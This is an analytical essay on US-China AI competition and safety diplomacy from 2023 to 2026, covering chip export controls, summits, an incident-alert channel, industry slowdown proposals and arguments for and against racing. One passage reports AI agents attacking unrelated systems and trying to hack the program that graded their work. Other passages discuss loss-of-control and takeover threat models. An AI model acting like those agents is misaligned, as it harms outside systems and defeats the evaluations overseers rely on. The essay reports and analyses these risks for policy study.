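In November 2023 Britain held the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models. It listed "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the causes. The signatories presented the threat as coming almost entirely from the technology and named no country as the danger. They promised to share research, make policy at home and meet again, but no government accepted a limit on what it could build.

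Two weeks earlier, the US government had tightened its controls on exports of AI chips to China, which it first imposed in October 2022. In September 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States used to be content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but that in advanced chips it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". The Commerce Department justified the controls by saying that China might use the chips for purposes such as designing weapons, speeding up military decisions and monitoring its own citizens.

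Developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, so the 2022 rule required a licence for chips that could both calculate very fast and exchange data quickly. Nvidia, the leading designer, then made a version for China that calculated as fast but exchanged data more slowly, so it needed no licence. In October 2023 the department closed this gap by dropping the data-exchange test and looking mainly at computing power, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay under the new limit. The rules also cover chipmaking machines, as well as chips that foreign factories make with American technology, including those from the Taiwanese factories that produce most of the best chips. But a Chinese company could still rent time on the restricted chips in a data centre abroad.

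The declaration and the controls are compatible, because a government can fear both AI in general and Chinese AI in particular. But only the controls imposed any burden, and the burden on China was considerable.

Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in November 2023 that their officials should talk about AI. The officials met in Geneva in May 2024, where the Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. In November 2024 the two presidents agreed that people, rather than AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This joint restriction was very small, because neither government had shown any wish to let AI make that decision.

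### The Chinese position

China's government has named both threats too, often in the same document. Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, the day after the United States tightened its chip controls. The initiative calls on developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It also opposes using "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" to disrupt the AI supply chain, plainly a reference to the chip controls.

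The most explicit Chinese description of loss of control is in an AI safety framework published in September 2024 by the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards. The committee warned that AI might one day acquire resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and try to take control from people. Few official American texts contain so strong a warning. The framework is better evidence that at least some Chinese officials take the danger seriously than Xi's calls for AI to stay under human control. Xi may be saying what foreign audiences want to hear, but the committee was writing mainly for Chinese engineers and companies.

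However, the framework is not legally binding, and China's binding rules deal mostly with other dangers. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow rules on content, and those whose services could sway public opinion must also pass a security assessment. These rules are a form of unilateral restraint, but they exempt systems that a company does not offer to the public, and a dangerous model could escape control before its developer released it.

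When describing the threat from their rival, American officials mostly talk about what China would do if it won, while Chinese officials talk about what the United States is already doing to hold China back. In October 2022, the day after the first US chip controls, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman accused the United States of abusing export controls to keep its "sci-tech hegemony". In March 2023, Xi said that Western countries, led by the United States, were pursuing "containment, encirclement and suppression" of China.

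These complaints fit China's interests, since a country that is behind in chips has reason to ask for open trade and equal rights to develop AI. The United States, as the leading country, likewise has reason to call its restrictions a security measure. China has also restricted exports itself. In December 2024, one day after a new round of American controls, it banned exports of gallium and germanium to the United States. Both metals are used in chips. China suspended the ban in November 2025 as part of a trade truce.

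Meanwhile China has been competing to develop AI faster. A 2017 government plan set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and in 2024 the state set up a fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) to build up its chip industry. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, that AI brought unprecedented risks and that China needed warning systems for them. In the same speech he called for a national effort to master advanced chips. Chinese officials would say that they had no choice but to compete because the United States was denying them technology. Jervis's account of the security dilemma would predict roughly this response.

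### "The AI race is America's to win"

President Trump's second administration openly put the threat from rival states first. In February 2025 Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety". He warned other governments that working with authoritarian states on technology would let those states into their information systems. About 60 countries, including China, signed the summit's closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused.

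That July the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, signed by Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios, his AI adviser David Sacks and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. They wrote that "The AI race is America's to win" and that the plan's purpose was "global AI dominance". Most of its 90 or so recommendations aimed to speed up American AI by removing regulations, building data centres and producing more electricity. Others aimed to restrict rival states' access to the technology, through chips that report their location so that the government could catch smugglers, and through new export controls on parts for chip-making machines.

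A smaller part of the plan covers dangers from the technology. According to the plan, developers poorly understand how frontier systems work inside. It recommends research into understanding and controlling these systems, and government tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It does not recommend building anything more slowly.

Three days later in Shanghai, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI and warned that AI might become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. American officials had no interest in such an organisation. In September 2025 Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally.

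The United States restricted China's access to chips less consistently than its talk of dominance suggests. In April 2025 the government stopped Nvidia from selling the H20 chip to China without a licence, but in July it relented. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the aim was to sell the Chinese just enough to get their developers "addicted" to American technology. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government got a quarter of the proceeds. Officials who believed that survival depended on keeping China behind would hardly have allowed these sales for a share of the revenue. Some of them may have thought that dependence on American chips would hold China back more than a ban, which would push it to make its own. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, which suggests that they thought so too.

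### From Beijing to New York, May to September 2026

Shortly before Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Kratsios wrote a memo accusing Chinese organisations of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). The summit was friendlier, and the two governments announced new channels for consultation. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, credited the meeting with bringing AI into a more pragmatic dialogue between the two countries. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists were less sure that the channels would achieve much.

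Treasury secretary Scott Bessent did more than any other American official to build on them, and he also made some of the strongest statements of the rival threat. In June he called China getting ahead the biggest risk America faced from AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). On 8 September he went further, and came close to a textbook securitization, by saying that if China pulled away in AI, "nothing else would matter". He added that there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won, according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026).

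Twelve days later, in Manhattan, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that the two governments alert each other to serious AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the talks did not cover chip controls. Leaving them out probably made agreement easier, since the two sides had quickly got stuck on the subject in Geneva in 2024. It also meant China could not bargain over the American policy it most objected to.

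### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Between Bessent's two statements, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI company that develops the Claude models, argued that both threats were real and that one plan could deal with them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must improve AI more slowly, and gave two reasons for having changed his mind.

One was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He wrote that progress had become drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build the next generation. If this process, known as recursive self-improvement, went unchecked, it could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

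The other reason was an incident involving OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A large group of AI agents attacked computer systems that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had told them to attack. Some sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and the agents tried to hack into the program grading their work. The incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei argued that a more capable group with the same tendencies could do catastrophic harm. He worried that within six to 12 months such a group might be able to take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also wrote that similar, less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

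He proposed three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier AI company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. They would check that the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in the same way.
- **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some of this would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rival companies may agree among themselves.
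- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could check compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to embedded evaluators, regardless of what other companies did. This resembles unilateral restraint, but evaluators only observe, and the commitment did not by itself require Anthropic to build anything more slowly. Coordination among democracies would limit speed, but only among countries that do not fear one another. Only global coordination would involve joint restriction between rivals, and Amodei promised least for that step.

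*Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that, in the essay, Amodei also asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to ...". He also wanted it to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (ABC News, 2026) reported that he feared Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, "creating significant national security risk".

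A hypothetical example illustrates how the slowdown and the chip controls interact. Suppose American companies are 12 months ahead of Chinese ones and then halve their speed. If Chinese companies continue at full speed, they gain half a month every month and catch up in two years. If a chip shortage slows them to three-quarters speed, catching up takes four years. If they agree to halve their speed too, they don't catch up. For someone who fears both loss of control and a Chinese lead, chip controls therefore allow more time for caution at home, though the example doesn't address whether the American lead is worth protecting.

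The same numbers look different to China, because denial would put it further behind and an agreement to slow down together would then keep it there.

### The reply from Beijing

China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", in remarks published on 14 September by the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper. As Stan points out, the ministry was treating one executive's essay as White House policy. But Amodei had asked for a slowdown that the White House opposed, and for stricter chip rules than it then had.

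The *Global Times* also quoted three Chinese researchers, whose objections were more specific. Xiang Ligang, who follows technology policy, said that Amodei accepted that slowing AI down would eventually require China's cooperation, but also called for restrictions on chips, computing power and models to slow China down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese companies that give their models away. Liu Shaoshan of the Shenzhen Institute said that once people describe AI as a technology that will determine national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" and stops being an ordinary business.

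Xiang's objection matters most for joint restriction. Amodei could answer that rivals can cooperate on one danger while still competing, as the superpowers did with the 1963 test ban. But neither superpower was then blocking the other's uranium supply. A closer comparison is the suspicion the Soviets may have had of the American atomic plan in 1946.

Xiao's point about Anthropic's commercial interest is also fair, but it applies to only part of the essay. Anthropic would gain if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips. It is less clear what Anthropic would gain by admitting outside evaluators when its competitors did not have to do the same.

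In the quoted objections, people disputed who would have to hold back and from what position. None of them denied that AI might escape control.

### What other American voices said

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, also slowed some of his company's work that month. "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness," he wrote. He did not say whether pressure from Chinese companies could justify it, and he may have chosen the word "American" deliberately. OpenAI separately called on governments worldwide to set up secure channels for sharing information about threats and weaknesses, according to ABC News. This was close to what Bessent was proposing to the Chinese.

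Trump showed little interest in slowing AI development. He told reporters in Ireland in September, "Whoever wins with AI wins." If he is right, being ahead is worth almost anything, so *r* in the two-state model is very large.

### The September summit

Xi paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. In his opening remarks he spoke of a shared responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". At the end of the visit each government published its own list of results. The Chinese one, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), has AI in seventh place, just above the lease of two giant pandas to Atlanta's zoo. The two governments agreed on three things:

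- They would set up a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI.
- The next exchange would take place in November.
- They would create a channel between them for communicating about AI incidents.

The White House published much the same list. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it also announced that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. The Chinese list doesn't mention this and calls the new forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference in wording hardly matters in itself, but it suggests that the two governments may also differ over what counts as an incident.

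Berkowitz noted that nobody had explained which incidents would call for using the channel, or what either side would have to tell the other. That had not changed by 17 November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Some analysts thought the AI agreement was still the most important result of the visit, ahead of the extended tariff truce, according to The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026). Sarah Kreps of Cornell University was more cautious. She told ABC News that both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe, but both had also declared AI's importance to global competition, which made it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

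Neither government agreed to slow AI down. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The channel was a response to the threat of loss of control and other accidents, which could hurt both countries. It was for sharing information, which a state can do without limiting itself or its rival.

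### The White House accord

Four days after Xi left, Trump gathered the heads of the leading American AI companies at the White House to sign a one-page safety agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that the companies accepted "four layers of controls and auditing", which include checks by outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. The accord mentions possible future "laws or regulations" but does not specify what they might contain.

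The signatories and officials disagreed about what the accord had achieved. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Sacks treated the matter as settled because the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them.

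The accord responded to danger from the technology, and Basu describes it as Washington's answer to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. But it left each company to police itself and set no limit on speed. It was weak as unilateral restraint by the United States, because the government promised nothing and could not penalise a company that broke its commitments. The American aerosol ban of 1978, by comparison, was legally binding.

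A government that fears falling behind might favour this kind of agreement because it can ask companies for tests and audits, which take little time, without asking them to wait. The same approach would suit a government that dislikes regulation, as this US administration does, so the accord cannot show how far fear of China explains American policy.

In November, Amodei called for more in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which sets out five principles for American legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to testing and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and control the pace of frontier AI more generally. Setting such limits in American law would be a fully unilateral form of restraint.

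But Amodei did not want the United States to go too far alone. He called a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He praised the White House for the incident channel and repeated that the United States should seek coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", despite Chinese objections to this combination in September.

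### Bessent's speech and the new chip limits

Bessent gave the fullest official account of the new dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. He said the United States wanted "to de-risk, not to decouple", according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). He said the dialogue would guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them.

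Exchanging methods for testing AI models could be useful to both countries. A developer that learns a better way to find dangerous behaviour can make its own models safer, which also benefits rival countries if an escaped system would harm everyone. But a test for whether a model can plan a cyberattack also contains expert knowledge about cyberattacks. American officials faced the same problem when they tried to share nuclear safety methods.

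Bessent said that "our interests will not always coincide" and did not claim that the dialogue would end the rivalry. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that the plan he described contained no commitment to slow AI down. His position may not have changed since September, because someone can believe that losing the race would be a disaster and still want a way to contact the other side in case of accidents.

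Six days after the speech, and three days before the presidents were due to meet again, the Commerce Department tightened the chip controls. The new limits also covered data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power, a restriction Amodei had asked for in September. His essay may have had little to do with it, since Washington was also dealing with a scandal at Nvidia over alleged Chinese spying. By mid-November the government had acted on his call to deny China computing power, but on none of his proposals to limit how fast American companies develop AI.

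### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. They held hands and hugged but did not resolve their disputes over chips, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Xi again urged the two countries to coordinate on AI safety and keep AI under human control. Trump told the summit that the United States opposed global rules that could hold AI back, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

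The meeting produced one new understanding. Bessent said the next day that the presidents had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes well beyond the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is hard to tell how far because Bessent described it in two ways. He spoke first of human involvement in "any military decisions", and then of a rule that AI should not act by itself in "major military actions". A drone that picks its own target would break the broader version but might not break the narrower one.

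This was formally a joint restriction, but it limits how the two armed forces use AI and doesn't require either country to develop it more slowly. It would also be very hard to check, since an attack looks the same from outside whether an officer approved it or a computer launched it. The biological weapons treaty, which the Soviet Union secretly broke, had the same weakness. But commanders have their own reasons to keep control of their weapons, so they may be less tempted to cheat here, at least until human decisions become too slow to win a battle.

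BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reported that the presidents had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but it did not list any. It is unclear whether officials held the separate exchange that both governments had promised for November or, if they did, what they agreed. The presidents' conversation may have replaced it, since Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue.

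### Shared warnings and separate programmes

By the end of November 2026, the two governments were responding to the two threats with different kinds of measure.

| Measure, autumn 2026 | Main threat behind it | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue and incident channel | Technology | Nothing |
| White House accord | Technology | American companies, if they choose to comply |
| Chip limits of 16 November | Rival | China only |
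| People in military decisions | Both | Both armed forces, without checks |

Bessent said the military agreement had been possible because it had "nothing to do with competition" and the rivalry would not affect it. In the same interview, he said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The two governments cooperated on the parts of the problem where doing so would not change who was ahead, whereas governments dealing with CFCs had been able to limit the dangerous chemicals themselves.

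Sharing information still has some value because, as in the two-state model, both governments could gain from learning how harmful the technology is. An incident report could provide evidence of this. A government has little reason to invent an embarrassing accident, although it might exaggerate one in the hope that its rival will slow down. It has stronger reasons to keep quiet. If it reported that an AI system had broken out of a laboratory, its rival would also learn that the laboratory had a system able to do so.

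Commentators have compared the incident channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in June 1963, after slow communication had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. The hotline did not limit weapons, and both sides went on building them. The test ban followed within two months, but it came from years of separate negotiations, so the hotline is at most a sign that relations had improved. American experience with China is less encouraging. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Chinese defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart.

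Nuclear accidents offer a closer comparison. When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing for two days, until workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted a convention requiring countries to report any nuclear accident that might send dangerous radiation across a border. The Soviet Union, the United States and China all joined. The convention did not restrict their reactors or weapons, but it defined which accidents governments must report, and radiation detectors abroad made those accidents hard to hide. The American and Chinese governments have published no such definition for AI. If an AI system escaped control in one country and spread quietly through computers in the other, its victims might not be able to tell where it came from.

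## Is a rival's possible lead a good reason to speed up AI?

Bessent said that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled ahead in AI, but he gave little argument for this. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued for it in 2024 in "Situational Awareness", mainly in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*. His case is harder to dismiss than the slogans of 2026 because he thinks people could lose control of AI and sees an American lead as the best protection against that.

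### The case for acceleration

The argument has four premises:

- The first state to build superintelligence will be able to dominate the others.
- The rival will try to build it whether or not one's own country holds back.
- The rival would do worse things with it.
- A country that is well ahead can afford to slow down and make its AI safe.

If all four are true, a government that holds back alone just leaves the dangerous work to a rival it has good reason to fear.

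Aschenbrenner also considers joint restriction, but calls the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that governments that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see that falling a few months behind could leave them behind permanently. Each would then want to break the treaty before the other did. He adds that climate treaties have gone badly, even though climate change seems like a much easier problem. The ozone treaty went well, but it is weak evidence against his view, because CFCs gave no state power over another.

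He wants an alliance of democracies to get about two years ahead and use part of that lead to work on safety. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference if China accepted rules on safety and on the spread of dangerous AI. He compares this to the United States' offer to help other countries with nuclear power if they gave up nuclear weapons. The plan would therefore speed up AI first and later lead to a kind of joint restriction, on terms that the winner sets.

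Later defenders have mostly kept the first three premises. When researchers and public figures called for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025, the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, replied that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China", according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. After Amodei's first essay in September 2026, *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) endorsed Trump's view that whoever wins AI wins. US House Speaker Mike Johnson said that America would lose its edge under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026).

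Johnson's version leaves out the safety part of the argument. Aschenbrenner values a lead partly because the leader can give some of it up by slowing down to work on safety. If the leader never intends to slow down, the lead protects it only from China.

### How decisive would a lead be?

Aschenbrenner's main example of a decisive technological lead is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and ample time to dig in, but an American-led coalition destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years. He thinks superintelligent AI, doing the work of billions of engineers, could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years might be as decisive as the coalition's.

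A century of progress in a decade is ten years of ordinary progress per year. At that rate, a lead of two or three years would match the coalition's. A lead of eight months would be worth about seven years of military technology, and a lead of four months about three. Those are useful advantages, but much smaller than the one the coalition had when it beat Iraq. Aschenbrenner says that a lead of months could be decisive if AI improved itself quickly enough, but that is a stronger assumption.

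Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons, so the argument works only if superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. Aschenbrenner suggests that better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones could sabotage the weapons, and robot factories could make thousands of interceptors for every missile. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Matthew Rendall and two colleagues, cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat even methods that a superintelligence designed. The paper also cites other sceptics, who point out that a brilliant invention still has to be procured and produced.

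The leading country's president would also need the nerve to trust an AI system's report that it had found every Chinese missile, when a single missed missile could destroy a city.

Nobody can rule out that a lead in AI would give a state a decisive advantage, and a government that puts the chance at one in ten still has reason to worry. But *r*, the value of being ahead in the two-state model, should then reflect that one-in-ten chance, not the certainty assumed in "Whoever wins with AI wins."

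### Is China racing for the same thing?

The race with China that Aschenbrenner described in 2024 was mostly a prediction. He wrote about what would happen "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party woke up to artificial general intelligence (AGI). He expected it to compete by building power stations and data centres faster than Americans could, and by stealing American algorithms from poorly guarded laboratories.

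Some scholars doubt that China has joined the race. Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's study *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), which concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that neither country has imposed the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons, that American sales of advanced chips to China would be strange in a race, and that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies.

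Evidence about Chinese policy supports the same conclusion. Kyle Chan told a US House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers wanted to use AI across the economy, in manufacturing, health care, research and government services, and were not aiming at AGI. He said China's military also wanted AI.

Defenders of acceleration can point to Chinese companies. The American Enterprise Institute cited Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Associated Press' *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S* (September 2026) described both countries as racing to build more powerful models while voicing concern about them.

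Both descriptions can be accurate, because the government and the companies may want different things. A state that wants AI for its factories will pay for chips, power stations and engineers, which a company can use to pursue superintelligence. The United States got a long way towards frontier AI without a government programme to build superintelligence, and China could do the same. So the lack of an official Chinese goal is weak evidence that China won't build superintelligence.

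It is better evidence about whether China would agree to hold back. A government that mainly wants productive factories gives up less by forgoing superintelligence than one that has staked its security on building it first. American officials could also affect China's willingness to hold back. Rendall and colleagues warn that if American officials treat China as an opponent in a race, Chinese officials may decide that they must race too.

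### Whose power would be worse?

Aschenbrenner fears a Chinese victory mainly because it could lead to permanent dictatorship. Past dictators had to worry about coups and revolts because soldiers and police could refuse to obey. A ruler with an obedient robot army would not have that worry, and could use AI to check every citizen for disloyalty. Aschenbrenner prefers democracies because they can discover that they were wrong and change course, and he says his argument doesn't rely on American values being better.

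That is a serious argument, but an American superintelligence could also weaken democracy. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) point out that a system able to overpower foreign armies would give the few people who controlled it a similar advantage over other Americans, making a coup far easier. A government racing a rival would also have to build the system quickly and in secret, so voters and legislators would have little chance to limit its use.

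Katzke and Futerman accept all this and still prefer that the United States win, provided that it stays a liberal democracy. But if all this is true, a US win and a rival's win would differ less than the two governments do today.

Chinese officials can likewise argue that an American lead would be decisive, that the Americans will build superintelligence anyway, that American dominance would be worse, and that a Chinese lead would leave time for caution. If both governments believe this argument, both will race, and at most one will get the lead it was counting on.

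The harder comparison is between a rival's dominance and losing control of AI. Rendall and colleagues quote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. The paper recalls the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warns that officials who think this way might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind. Arthur Compton, a physicist on the wartime bomb project, took the opposite view to the slogan when his colleagues were considering whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending the human race.

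People can recover from most kinds of defeat but not from extinction, which supports Compton's view. Aschenbrenner would answer that a dictatorship backed by superintelligence might last for ever. If he is right, the difference between defeat and extinction is smaller than it seems.

### Does a lead buy time for safety?

According to Aschenbrenner, a two-year lead would let the leader pause for six months at a critical moment or devote much of its computing power to safety research, while a two-month lead would leave it no margin.

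No recent estimate puts the American lead close to two years. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier. By September, Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, were only four months behind, according to a report from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. A six-month pause would use up most of an eight-month lead and outlast a four-month one.

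Gilad Abiri argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that leads in AI never last. He cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. He calls the policy of giving up safety rules to stay ahead the "Regulation Sacrifice", and says it rests on promises of a durable lead, faster innovation and greater security.

Later figures from Bloomberg Intelligence, a research service, complicate this by showing that a gap remained. It averaged 10% to 15% over the year before the service's July 2026 report, then fell to 9% in May and a record low of 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The two sets of figures may measure different things, so they can't show whether the gap widened after Abiri's period. Chinese developers seem to be good at reaching the level American ones had reached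 some months earlier. Overtaking them may be harder, because a company in front has nobody to copy.

The size of the gap also depends on the task. When the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, it claimed that K3 was comparable to the best American models, the researcher Chris McGuire wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. American and British government testers then measured its ability to carry out cyberattacks. K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. That result matters more to a military planner than an average over general benchmarks. CAISI's estimate also covers only models that companies have released, not those that either side keeps in its laboratories.

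Defenders of speeding up have two good replies to the point about short leads. First, the United States could lengthen its lead by protecting its laboratories from spies and tightening chip controls, as Aschenbrenner urged in 2024 and Amodei in 2026. Second, each month of lead may soon contain more progress. If AI doubles the speed of AI research, a six-month lead will contain as much progress as a year's lead did before.

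Neither reply is quite an argument for speed, though. Guarding algorithms and withholding chips keep technology from a rival, and a country can do both while slowing down at home. Faster progress makes a six-month lead a bigger advantage, but it still gives safety researchers only six months.

The theory partly supports Aschenbrenner. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* assumes that a state runs a 15% risk of catastrophe if it races and none if it pauses. The temptation to race is strongest when two states are nearly level. If the gap is larger, the leader may do better to pause, because it is likely to win anyway. But in some of these cases the state behind keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake a careful leader, so the more desperate state would be taking the greater risks.

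A leading state also has to be willing to give up some of its lead. When Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk asked the industry to slow down in September 2026, Trump called the people asking for this a "negative force" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He and his allies dismissed the safety warnings as overblown or self-serving (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). More generally, a government that races because it thinks a few months could decide everything will find it hard to give up six months, and harder the closer it gets.

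Abiri would avoid the trade-off. He argues that well-designed rules often help companies innovate by reducing uncertainty. Much of the research he draws on concerns environmental regulation, where firms have sometimes made money from cleaner products, as DuPont hoped to do from CFC substitutes. His argument may hold for testing, audits and clear liability rules, but it can't hold for a deliberate slowdown, because the purpose of a slowdown is to delay the product.

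### "The Manhattan Trap"

Katzke and Futerman accept the main assumptions behind the case for racing, but argue that these assumptions make a race a terrible idea. The assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about survival.

Suppose the United States is about to build such a system. China then has a strong reason to stop it, since the finished system could destroy China's nuclear deterrent. It might hack the project, or bomb data centres and chip factories in the hope of keeping the war limited. If American security is poor, it might also steal the system, which would end the American lead. Better security would make spying harder but give China more reason to attack.

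Katzke and Futerman find three ways in which the United States could avoid a serious risk of war:

- China might not realise what superintelligence could do. But then it wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no race to win.
- The United States might hide its progress. They think this very unlikely, because the project would need huge data centres and a great deal of electricity, and rivals could watch both.
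- China might expect to win. But it would expect this only in a close race, which leaves no time for safety.

The last of these is the most damaging to Aschenbrenner's plan. A lead long enough to allow caution is also long enough to frighten China into attacking. Aschenbrenner sees this problem, which is one reason he wants to offer China a deal once the outcome is clear. But the Chinese leadership would have to hold off attacking until the offer came, and then trust a promise of non-interference from a government about to become all-powerful.

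The assumptions behind a decisive advantage also make loss of control more likely. Such an advantage requires a sudden jump in ability, because rivals would have time to keep up or interfere if AI improved gradually. Safety methods that worked on one system might not work on another that was suddenly much stronger, and a system that could defeat every other country's army could presumably defeat the army of the country that built it.

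The trap argument applies only to people who accept these assumptions. Someone who expects AI to bring a large but not decisive advantage, as better aircraft or submarines might, can want a lead without expecting China to start a war over it. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that the United States can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence, and they thought in late 2024 that this was still the main American view. Their argument is much stronger against claims as sweeping as Bessent's.

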